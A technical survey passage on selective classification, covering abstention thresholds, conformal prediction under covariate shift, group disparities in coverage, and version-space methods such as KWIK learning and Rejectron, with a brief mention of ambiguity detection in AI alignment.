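D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question whether Bayesian inference should produce uncertainty away from the training data. For example, if there are only two hypotheses and they disagree everywhere, ruling one out removes all epistemic uncertainty, even about inputs unlike any in the training set. Whether uncertainty grows away from the data depends on the prior over functions, meaning the probabilities that the network's design and the prior over its weights together give to different input-output rules.

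To study this without approximation error, they used very wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process specifies the prior directly through a kernel $k(x,x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$s^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x_*$. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the first term is constant and $k(x_*,x_i)$ shrinks as the two inputs move apart. The variance is therefore low near the data and returns to its prior level elsewhere. With the kernel of a ReLU network, the first term itself changes with the input and the covariance does not simply follow distance, so low variance need not mean that there are data nearby. D'Angelo and Henning found the same patterns when they ran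 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite networks. In an experiment with MNIST digits, one ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

Designing the prior over functions first is therefore attractive. The Ridgelet prior, for example, chooses a distribution over weights so that the network approximates a given Gaussian process. But D'Angelo and Henning point out that this method and similar ones enforce the chosen behaviour only on inputs that the designer specifies beforehand. The network may behave quite differently on other inputs, so the designer needs some idea of where the inputs might shift.

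They also argue that good generalisation can conflict with doubt about unfamiliar inputs. In one example with periodic data, a prior restricted to periodic functions had a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out data, compared with 0.029 for the squared-exponential prior, but it was also confident far beyond the training range. That confidence is a defect in a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In a classifier that abstains to avoid errors, it is useful if the pattern continues and harmful otherwise, and the training data cannot establish whether the pattern continues.

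## Does an abstention threshold set before a shift hold after it?

Someone who doesn't trust a classifier's probabilities can still use them to rank inputs, then check on labelled examples how often the classifier is wrong above a given threshold. This works for any source of scores, including a Bayesian average or a single network, but it measures the error rate for only one distribution of inputs. Unlike Chow's threshold, a threshold chosen to limit the selective risk may therefore have to change after a covariate shift.

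### Certifying a threshold on held-out data

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this check into a guarantee. The user chooses a limit on the selective risk, such as 5%, and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail. The method also needs a trained classifier and held-out labelled examples.

Suppose that at some threshold the classifier answers $n$ held-out examples and gets $k$ of them wrong. The observed error rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the method computes an upper bound $b$ on the true rate by solving

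$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'.$$

If the true error rate were $b$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors would be $\delta'$. For example, 300 answers without an error give a bound of about 1% for $\delta' = 0.05$.

The search starts with a threshold in the middle of the ranking. If the bound is below the limit, the search tries a lower threshold, at which the classifier answers more inputs. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. With $m$ held-out examples, this takes about $\log_2 m$ steps. Each step uses $\delta'$, which is $\delta$ divided by the number of steps, so the chance of any bound failing is at most $\delta$. The lowest threshold that passes has the most coverage.

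Suppose there are 1,250 held-out examples, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the search tries 11 thresholds. At one of them, the classifier answers 1,000 examples and makes 29 errors, an observed rate of 2.9%. The bound is about 4.6%, so this threshold meets a limit of 5%.

The guarantee doesn't require good confidence scores. If the scores rank inputs badly, the method has to abstain more often, or it may find no threshold that meets the limit.

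Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that had a 6.5% error rate without abstaining. With a 1% error limit and $\delta = 0.001$, the network classified 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. They report a bound of 0.99% for this threshold, which seems too low, because the network made about 31 errors on the 3,900 held-out images it classified, and their formula gives a bound of at least 1.3% for those counts.

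The proof treats the held-out examples that the classifier answers as random draws from the inputs it will answer in use. Each draw then has the same chance of being an error as a future answer, so the binomial formula applies. This requires the held-out and future inputs to come from the same distribution. After a covariate shift, the bound still holds for the old inputs but may not hold for the new ones.

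### The same answers in different proportions

Suppose that the inputs in the example above are of two kinds. The classifier is wrong on 1% of the easy inputs that it answers and on 20% of the hard ones. In the held-out set, 90% of the answered inputs are easy, so the selective risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029.$$

After a shift, half of the answered inputs are hard, and the selective risk becomes

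$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.105.$$

This is more than twice the certified limit, although the classifier gives every input the same label and the same confidence as before.

The user may not notice the change. Coverage is easy to monitor because it doesn't require labels, and a large change in it would be a warning. But if the classifier answers 80% of the easy inputs and 80% of the hard ones, coverage stays at 80% whatever the mix.

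### Reweighting the held-out examples

If the user knows how the mix has changed, they can correct the estimate by weighting each example by the density ratio $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Easy inputs have gone from 90% to 50% of the mix, so each easy example gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. Hard inputs have gone from 10% to 50%, so each hard example gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

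| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Weight per example | 0.56 | 5 | |
| Weighted answers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted errors | 5 | 100 | 105 |

The weighted error rate is 105/1,000, or 10.5%, which is the correct rate for the new mix. But half of the total weight now rests on only 100 examples, so the estimate is less precise. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for the number of unweighted examples that would be equally informative:

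$$\hat{n} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360.$$

The rule understates the standard error here because the hard examples have both the largest weights and the most variable outcomes. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 360 ordinary examples from the new mix.

The binomial bound no longer applies directly, because weighted errors are not counts. It applies again if we keep each held-out example with a probability proportional to its weight. Here, that means keeping every hard example and a random ninth of the easy ones, which leaves about 200 examples distributed like the new inputs. With 21 errors among them, the bound is about 17%, compared with 4.6% before the shift.

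The threshold therefore has to rise. If the error rates on easy and hard inputs are unchanged, hard inputs can make up at most 21% of the answers to keep the true selective risk at or below 5%. Certifying that limit would require a lower share. A higher threshold can lower the share only if it removes a larger fraction of the hard inputs than of the easy ones.

In practice the weights are usually unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled test inputs by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, up to a constant that cancels. A probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9, and a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so a small error in a probability near 1 can change the weight a lot. In their experiment, one type of classifier sometimes returned a probability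 of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Such a limit keeps the calculation stable but adds no information about inputs that the held-out set doesn't cover.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, conformal prediction returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. One way to measure how badly a label fits an input is to subtract the classifier's predicted probability for that label from one. The method computes this score for the true label of every held-out example and finds a cutoff that about 90% of the scores are at or below. For a new input, it returns every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

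If the new example comes from the same distribution as the $n$ held-out ones, its misfit is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values. This is why the cutoff works even if the classifier is bad. Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely, because the new example is more likely to resemble held-out examples with large weights. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore give held-out example $i$ the probability

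$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new input, and compute the cutoff from this weighted distribution. The remaining probability, $w(x)/\big(\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)\big)$, goes to an infinite misfit. If it exceeds 10%, the cutoff for a 90% guarantee is infinite and the set contains every label. The method therefore admits complete ignorance about an input that is much more typical of the new distribution than of the held-out data.

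Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. The task was to predict a number, so the method returned intervals instead of label sets. They created a shift by resampling the test inputs with known weights, and averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data:

| Test inputs and method | Share of intervals containing the true value (target 90%) |
|---|---|
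| No shift, unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shift, unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Weighting restored the average but made the results vary more between splits. They varied about as much as the unweighted method's results did without a shift when that method used only $\hat n$ held-out examples, so the rule of thumb worked well in this case.

A guarantee on label sets does not give the same guarantee on selective risk. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs answers when its set contains one label and abstains when the set contains both. Sets with both labels are always right, so if they make up 80% of the sets, all the errors fall among the 20% of inputs that the classifier answers. A 90% guarantee allows errors on 10% of all inputs, which is half of those answered. In general, if the sets miss the true label with probability at most $\alpha$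 and a share $\kappa$ of them contain a single label, the selective risk is at most $\alpha/\kappa$. This bound is weak when coverage is low, although users would expect a classifier that abstains often to give the most reliable answers.

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues note that guaranteeing the same for almost every individual input, whatever the distribution, is too strong a requirement.

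### When the ranking gets worse

Reweighting moves the threshold but does not change how the inputs are ranked. Rabanser and Papernot tested whether that ranking stays useful under shift. At each coverage, they measured the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the perfect-ordering bound.

They began with the two interlocking crescents from their noise experiment. They trained a classifier on the original points and then sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them sideways and down. Next they used CIFAR-10-C, which contains damaged versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, and pooled 15 kinds of damage at each intensity. Finally, they tested a tumour detector on Camelyon17, whose test images of tissue come from a different hospital than its training images.

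The gap widened as the shifts became stronger. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that the classifiers become confidently wrong. They recommend combining abstention with training for robustness or with a way to detect shifts.

Part of the widening would occur even if the ranking were no worse relative to chance. A classifier with accuracy $a$ and random scores has an average gap of $-a\ln a$, which is 0.095 for 90% accuracy and 0.31 for 60%. Lower accuracy leaves more errors to rank, so the same quality of ranking gives a larger gap. The larger gap is still a problem for users, because they receive more wrong predictions.

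The three tests also differ in how well they represent covariate shift. The crescents' points kept their labels when they moved, so a location that had belonged to one crescent could then contain points from the other. The move therefore changed $p(y|x)$ as well as $p(x)$. The damaged images are a better test, because damage seldom changes what a picture shows. On Camelyon17, some of the loss may come from batch normalisation, which Seligmann and colleagues found to be the main cause of poor performance on that dataset.

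### Comparing an input with past errors

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, look for scores that rank inputs better under covariate shift. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but instead of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the two groups to separate are the inputs that the classifier labels correctly, with density $p_c(x)$, and those that it labels incorrectly, with density $p_w(x)$. For any given share of correct answers withheld, the fewest errors get through if the classifier answers when

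$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \ge \gamma$$

for some threshold $\gamma$.

This agrees with Chow's rule. If $q(x)$ is the chance that the answer for $x$ is correct and $\pi$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks inputs by their chance of being classified correctly. Pure covariate shift doesn't change $q(x)$ or the ideal ranking, but it does change the ratio. For the answered inputs in the example above, the ratio rises from 2.96 to 11.6 for easy inputs and from 0.12 to 0.47 for hard ones when the mix goes from 90/10 to 50/50. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude the hard inputs before the shift and accept them afterwards. So even an ideal score needs a new threshold if its values depend on the mix.

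The two densities are unknown for a real network, so Heng and Soh consider several ways to approximate their ratio. The top softmax probability gives the ideal order if it equals the true chance of being correct for every input. The logit margin, which is the difference between the two highest scores before the softmax, gives approximately the same order if the other labels have negligible probability. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the margins, because it divides them all by the same number.

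Their new scores use distances instead. The method runs the classifier on labelled training examples and separates the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. For a new input, it measures the distances in the network's feature space to the $k$ nearest examples of each type. If $u_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest correct example and $v_i$ the distance to the $i$-th nearest error, the score is

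$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log v_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log u_i.$$

An input twice as far from past errors as from past successes scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An ordinary nearest-neighbour score measures only how familiar the input is, so it can be high in a region where the classifier often makes mistakes. A second version fits Gaussian distributions to the features of correct and incorrect examples and compares the input's distances to their centres. Heng and Soh also add each distance score to the logit margin, using a constant to bring the two to a similar scale.

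They tested the scores on three image classifiers. CLIP learns from pictures with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions of the labels. EVA is a large network trained with labels, and ResNet-50 is a smaller, older one. The test sets combined ordinary ImageNet photographs with shifted ones, such as sketches and damaged images. The table gives the average AURC, where lower is better. CLIP's average covers seven test sets and the other two cover four, and each average includes ordinary ImageNet:

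| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.165 |
| Logit margin | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.364 |
| Neighbours, correct against incorrect | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.253 |
| Gaussians, correct against incorrect | 0.065 | 0.042 | 0.211 |
| Neighbours plus margin | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gaussians plus margin | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.158 |

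The best score reduced CLIP's AURC by 41% compared with the top softmax probability, but the logit margin alone accounted for about four fifths of that reduction. For ResNet-50, the best reduction was only 4%. On the sketch test set, the top softmax probability was the best score for ResNet-50, with an AURC of 0.234 compared with 0.241 for the Gaussians plus margin. On shifted Amazon product reviews, the best combination had an AURC of 0.136, compared with 0.139 for the top softmax probability.

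The comparison with past errors clearly improves on distance alone, but the optimality proofs give little evidence of how well it will work in a new setting. One proof assumes Gaussian features, and another assumes unlimited training data. The proof for the combined scores assumes that the densities have the product form that would make the sum optimal. All the distances are also measured from training examples, and a sketch may be far from both the successes and the errors.

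The distance scores can improve abstention even with few labels. On ordinary ImageNet, adding the neighbour score to the margin lowered the AURC from 0.048 to 0.046 with 1% of the labelled examples, and to 0.040 with all of them. But AURC averages over all thresholds, so these results don't show whether a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs would have the same selective risk on sketches.

### Groups that abstention serves badly

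The overall selective risk is a weighted average of the selective risks in different groups of inputs. If the risk is below 5% in every group, the overall risk stays below 5% when the proportions of the groups change, provided the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. A certificate for the average alone does not guarantee this, and abstention can widen the differences in risk between groups.

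*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of abstention in networks that had learned misleading cues. One of its five datasets tested whether networks could find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

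Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but its effect on the worst group varied. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximate Bayesian method, gave similar results.

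To see how abstention can lower accuracy, give each answer its confidence as a positive number if it is right and as a negative number if it is wrong. Suppose that these numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each group, and that the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1:

| Mean of signed confidence | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Accuracy with abstention |
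|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the second group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so removing the uncertain ones lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues found that training to reduce the error of the worst group mostly avoids this. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, but this training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

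Later work also examines which groups get answers. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three CLIP-type models on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on backgrounds that may not match, using thresholds targeting 80% coverage. With the logit margin as the score, coverage for the group answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Changing only the background changed the margin, so the score partly reflected whether the bird matched its surroundings.

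Using the highest logit instead of the margin reduced the difference in coverage to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall selective risk by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, NICO++, whose groups are six kinds of surroundings, it raised the worst group's selective risk by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did not consistently make coverage more even. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the highest logit with the margin plus random noise, since random abstention treats all groups equally but removes fewer errors. For one of the three models on NICO++, some amount of noise did at least as well as the highest logit on both coverage and risk.

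The logit margin was one of the best scores in Heng and Soh's averages, so coverage can be uneven even when the risk-coverage curve is good. Uneven coverage is not always a mistake. In the cow and camel example, the averaged classifier avoids confident errors by abstaining on every cow on sand, but it never gives an answer to someone whose cows all live on beaches.

Bayesian averaging can also make a classifier abstain more on a small group that is no harder to classify than a large one. Suppose that 95% of the examples in each group have the same label, and that the classifier estimates the two rates separately, starting from a uniform prior. With 2,000 examples the posterior predictive for that label is 0.95, but with 20 examples it is 0.91. With a threshold of 0.93, the classifier would answer for the large group and abstain for the small one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention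 can amplify existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using the broader groups that a small group belongs to when its own posterior is wide, instead of abstaining. This would help in the example above, where the two groups have the same rate, but could produce confident errors if the small group were different.

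## Can a classifier abstain safely without knowing how the inputs will change?

Reweighting a threshold requires information about the new inputs. A stricter rule for abstaining does not, but it makes strong assumptions about the labels. Suppose a classifier labels points on a line, and the true label is 0 below some unknown cutoff and 1 from there on. In the training data, every point up to 0.4 has the label 0 and every point from 0.6 on has the label 1, so the cutoff lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Every cutoff in this range gives 0.3 the label 0 and 0.8 the label 1, but the label of 0.5 depends on the cutoff. The strict rule answers where all the possible cutoffs give the same label and abstains between 0.4 and 0.6.

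The version space is the set of all hypotheses in a class that agree with every training label. Here, it contains every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. If the class includes the true rule and the training labels are all correct, the version space contains the true rule, so any label that all its hypotheses agree on is correct. This doesn't depend on $p(x)$, so it holds for any test inputs. An adversary who knows the true threshold could make the classifier abstain a thousand times by sending 0.5 each time, but could not make it answer wrongly.

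Bayesian averaging is less strict, so an adversary who knows the true hypothesis can exploit it, as in the earlier example with 100 hypotheses. If all thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 are equally probable, the point 0.59 has label 1 with probability 0.95. A classifier that answers when the probability of a label is above 0.90 will answer "1", which is wrong if the true threshold is 0.595.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove that no other rule can answer more inputs and still guarantee zero errors. If two hypotheses in the version space disagree about an input, either could be the truth, so any answer would be wrong in one of the two cases. They also show how much coverage to expect when the inputs do not shift. For a class of $|F|$ hypotheses and $m$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

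$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{|F|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the abstaining classifier answers at least 92.8% of inputs. Under the same conditions, a classifier that picks any hypothesis in the version space and always answers has an error rate of at most 0.76%. By these bounds, the user gives up about 7% of answers to avoid an error rate below 1%. After a shift, coverage can fall to zero, but the abstaining classifier still makes no errors.

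### Learning from each abstention

If someone supplies the correct label whenever the classifier abstains, the version space shrinks. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies this setting, called KWIK learning. An adversary may choose the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either answer correctly or output "I don't know" and then receive the label. The number of abstentions must also be limited.

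For a finite class with noiseless labels, the strict rule meets these requirements. The learner abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each label it then receives rules out at least one of them, and it abstains at most $|F|-1$ times. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a certain other patron is there. Ten patrons allow 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 labels to predict fights without error. Memorising the outcome for every possible group of patrons could take 1,024 labels.

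Other simple classes are much harder. Suppose an input is labeled "yes" only if certain features out of $n$ are all present. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "no" when unsure, and makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. A learner that must never make a mistake can need a number of abstentions that grows like $2^{n/2}$. For 40 features, that is roughly a million abstentions, compared with 41 mistakes. For thresholds on a line, the number of abstentions has no limit, because the adversary can always pick another point in the interval where the threshold could still lie.

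Noise also increases the number of abstentions. To estimate the bias of a coin to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the KWIK algorithm abstains for 738 flips. If it could observe the probability directly, it would abstain only once.

### Checking agreement with two hypotheses

A version space is often infinite, so a program cannot check its members one by one. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, found a shortcut for a system that translates questions into the symbols of a database query. They assume that each word contributes a fixed collection of symbols. The training data might contain these phrases:

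| Phrase | Symbols |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

Every mapping consistent with these examples translates "area of Ohio" as "area, OH", even though the examples do not settle whether "area" or "of" contributes the symbol for area. The phrase equals "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa", and subtracting and adding the symbols in the same way gives "area, OH".

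To check agreement quickly, Khani and colleagues allow the number of symbols per word to be any nonnegative real number, which makes the set of consistent mappings convex. They pick one mapping inside this set and draw a second at random from a small ball around it. If any two consistent mappings disagree about a phrase, the mappings that agree with the first pick form a lower-dimensional slice of the set, and the random draw has zero probability of landing on it. So if the two chosen mappings agree about the phrase, all consistent mappings do.

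Agreement between two neural networks does not provide this guarantee. Their predictions are not linear in their weights, and training does not draw them at random from all the networks that fit the data. They could agree because both learned to rely on the background of a photograph.

On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, every answer the system gave was correct. It recovered 70% of the individual symbols and 59% of the complete queries. The questions violated the model's assumptions, so the proof does not explain this result. Khani and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data from an adversarial distribution with some wrong labels. It made no errors there, while methods that picked a single mapping made some.

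### Ambiguous inductions in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have the same aim. They often illustrate the problem with a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. There is no known record of this experiment, but the chest-tube example above is a documented case of the same problem.

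A person looking at these photographs might notice that the labels could refer to tanks, weather or brightness, and ask which was meant. Alignment researchers call such a case an ambiguous induction. Noticing the ambiguity is different from finding the exact boundary of one concept. A learner that had settled on brightness might ask about photographs of medium brightness, and would then learn the boundary of the wrong concept precisely.

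*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists this problem as one of eight research areas. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists KWIK learning and a Bayesian view as ways to approach it. *Ambiguity Detection*, a later forum proposal, objects that nobody knows an efficient KWIK algorithm for classes as complex as neural networks. It also objects that KWIK learning assumes independent inputs from one distribution, but Li, Littman and Walsh let an adversary choose the inputs. The proposal suggests penalising a classifier for the share of all possible inputs to which it assigns a known label, so that "unknown" becomes the default. The proposal does not test this idea, and that share is difficult to measure for images.

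*Ambiguity Detection* also mentions an earlier proposal by Taylor, the conservative classifier, which abstains on inputs that are much more common in use than in training. It answers an input with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; k\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right),$$

where the user chooses $k$. This is the inverse of the ratio used for reweighting. The classifier never answers an input more than $k$ times as often as that input occurs in training. If its error rate in training is 1% and $k = 3$, it therefore gives wrong answers to at most 3% of the test inputs. An input that is ten times as common in use as in training gets an answer 30% of the time, and one that never occurs in training gets none.

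This guarantee requires both distributions, but it does not require the true rule to belong to a known class. The proposal relies on an accurate Bayesian model to predict the next input. Irrelevant differences between the distributions can also make the classifier useless. For example, if each input includes the date, every future input lies outside the training distribution, so the classifier always abstains.

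### When any new input could be the exception

The strict rule can fail to give useful answers even without a shift. Suppose there are a million possible photographs, of which at most one has the label "dog" and the rest have the label "cat". If the training set contains 10,000 different photographs, all labelled "cat", any photograph outside it might still be the dog, so the strict rule abstains on all of those. A classifier that always answers "cat" would be wrong about at most one of the million photographs.

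El-Yaniv and Wiener use a similar class to show that their coverage bound cannot be much improved. They also show that ordinary linear classifiers can have zero coverage. In their example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the labels. For any new point on an arc, some line separates the training data correctly but puts that point on the wrong side, so the classifier has to abstain however many examples it has seen. If the inputs instead come from a mixture of Gaussians, coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows.

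A prior can avoid this excessive caution. If the prior makes all the hypotheses about the dog equally probable, the chance that a given new photograph shows the dog is about one in a million, so a Bayesian classifier answers "cat" at any reasonable threshold. It is still vulnerable to an adversary who knows which photograph shows the dog.

A Bayesian classifier can still offer a guarantee against such an adversary if the prior gives the true rule a probability of at least $q$. Correct labels never lower this probability, because they only eliminate other rules. The rules that give a wrong label therefore have a total probability of at most $1-q$, and a classifier that answers only when a label's probability exceeds $1-q$ is never wrong. With a million equally probable rules, this threshold is so high that the classifier abstains on every new photograph, as under the strict rule. If the prior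 instead gives a probability of one half to "there is no dog", a classifier that answers above 0.90 is safe if there is no dog but remains vulnerable if there is one.

### Allowing a few errors

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) take a different approach that needs no prior. They require the classifier to misclassify only a small share of the test inputs, whatever those inputs are, and to abstain rarely on inputs like those in training. They don't directly limit abstention on the test inputs, because the classifier may need to abstain on all of them if they are all unfamiliar.

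The method uses a batch of unlabelled test inputs. In the dog example, suppose the batch contains 1,000 different photographs. Answering "cat" to all of them causes at most one error. If the batch instead contains 500 copies of one new photograph, answering "cat" could cause 500 errors, so the classifier should abstain on that photograph. A rule fixed before the test inputs arrive could not treat the two batches differently, so an adversary who found one error could repeat it without limit.

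The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the other classifiers in the class that fit all the training labels, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs that $h$ still answers.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

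Ordinary training can carry out step 2 on an artificial dataset. If there are $n$ test inputs, the dataset contains $n+1$ copies of each training example, labeled by $h$, and one copy of each test input that $h$ still answers, with the opposite of $h$'s label. Getting one training example wrong therefore adds $n+1$ errors, more than a classifier could avoid by disagreeing with $h$ on every test input. The classifier with the fewest errors fits all the training labels and disagrees with $h$ on as many of these test inputs as possible.

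The errors are few because the true rule also fits all the training labels. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, step 2 would find the true rule or one that disagreed with $h$ even more, and the algorithm would not stop. Each round excludes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training input, and because the region where it abstains is fairly simple, it seldom abstains on new inputs from the training distribution.

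In the threshold example, suppose $h$ puts the threshold at 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 5%, and 5 of 100 test inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.5. If another 5 lie between 0.5 and 0.6, no competing threshold disagrees with $h$ on more than 5 inputs, so Rejectron answers all 100. If instead 30 lie between 0.5 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 disagrees with $h$ on all 30, so Rejectron abstains on those and answers the other 70.

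The next table compares three rules on the dog example. It assumes that $h$ labels every photograph "cat", that $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and that the repeated photograph really is the dog:

| Rule | 1,000 different new photographs | 500 copies of the dog and 500 other new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only if the version space agrees | No answers | No answers |
| Bayesian average, threshold 0.90 | 1,000 answers, at most 1 error | 1,000 answers, 500 errors |
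| Rejectron | 1,000 answers, at most 1 error | 500 answers, no errors |

The bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. With $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, let

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n) + 8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron gives wrong answers to at most a fraction $2\varepsilon^*$ of future test inputs and abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from the training distribution. For thresholds with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, these limits are 22% and 11%. With a million examples, they are 2.5% and 1.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some classes. Without a shift, the error of ordinary learning falls much faster,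 roughly in proportion to $d/n$.

The error limit applies to generalised risk, so selective risk can be much higher. If the classifier answers only 10% of test inputs and gives wrong answers on 2% of all test inputs, its selective risk is 20%.

A classifier can't always wait for a batch of inputs before deciding, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the method can also be useful afterwards, for example to review an image filter's decisions once a day. They warn against using it when a group of people is missing from the training data, since abstaining on that group may harm it too, and recommend collecting more representative data instead.

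### Setting a price for abstention

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) returns to Chow's setting, where an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a fixed loss $c$. Its algorithm treats every rule in the version space as possibly true and chooses where to abstain to minimize the highest total loss under any of these rules. It needs only the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs.

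With $c = 0.1$, abstaining on 1,000 different photographs would give a loss of 100, while answering "cat" to all of them would give a loss of at most 1. If one photograph appears 500 times, answering it every time could give a loss of 500, compared with 50 for abstaining. The algorithm therefore makes the same choices as Rejectron in this example.

On average, the cost per test input is at most

$$c\,\text{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

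Here TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, the share of the test distribution that the training distribution does not account for. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For thresholds with $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.1$ and a TV of 0.1, the bound is 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013. Without a shift, only the second term remains, and it shrinks as quickly as in ordinary learning as $n$ grows. Kalai and Kanade avoid Rejectron's slower rate because they minimise the total loss on the test inputs, without separately limiting abstention on training-like inputs.

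To see where the first term comes from, suppose that 10% of the test inputs come from a region that the training data miss, and the rest are like the training inputs. Someone who knew the region could abstain only there, which would add $0.1c$ to the loss. The algorithm isn't given the region, but abstaining only there is one of the options it compares, and the option it chooses has a worst-case loss no higher than that option's.

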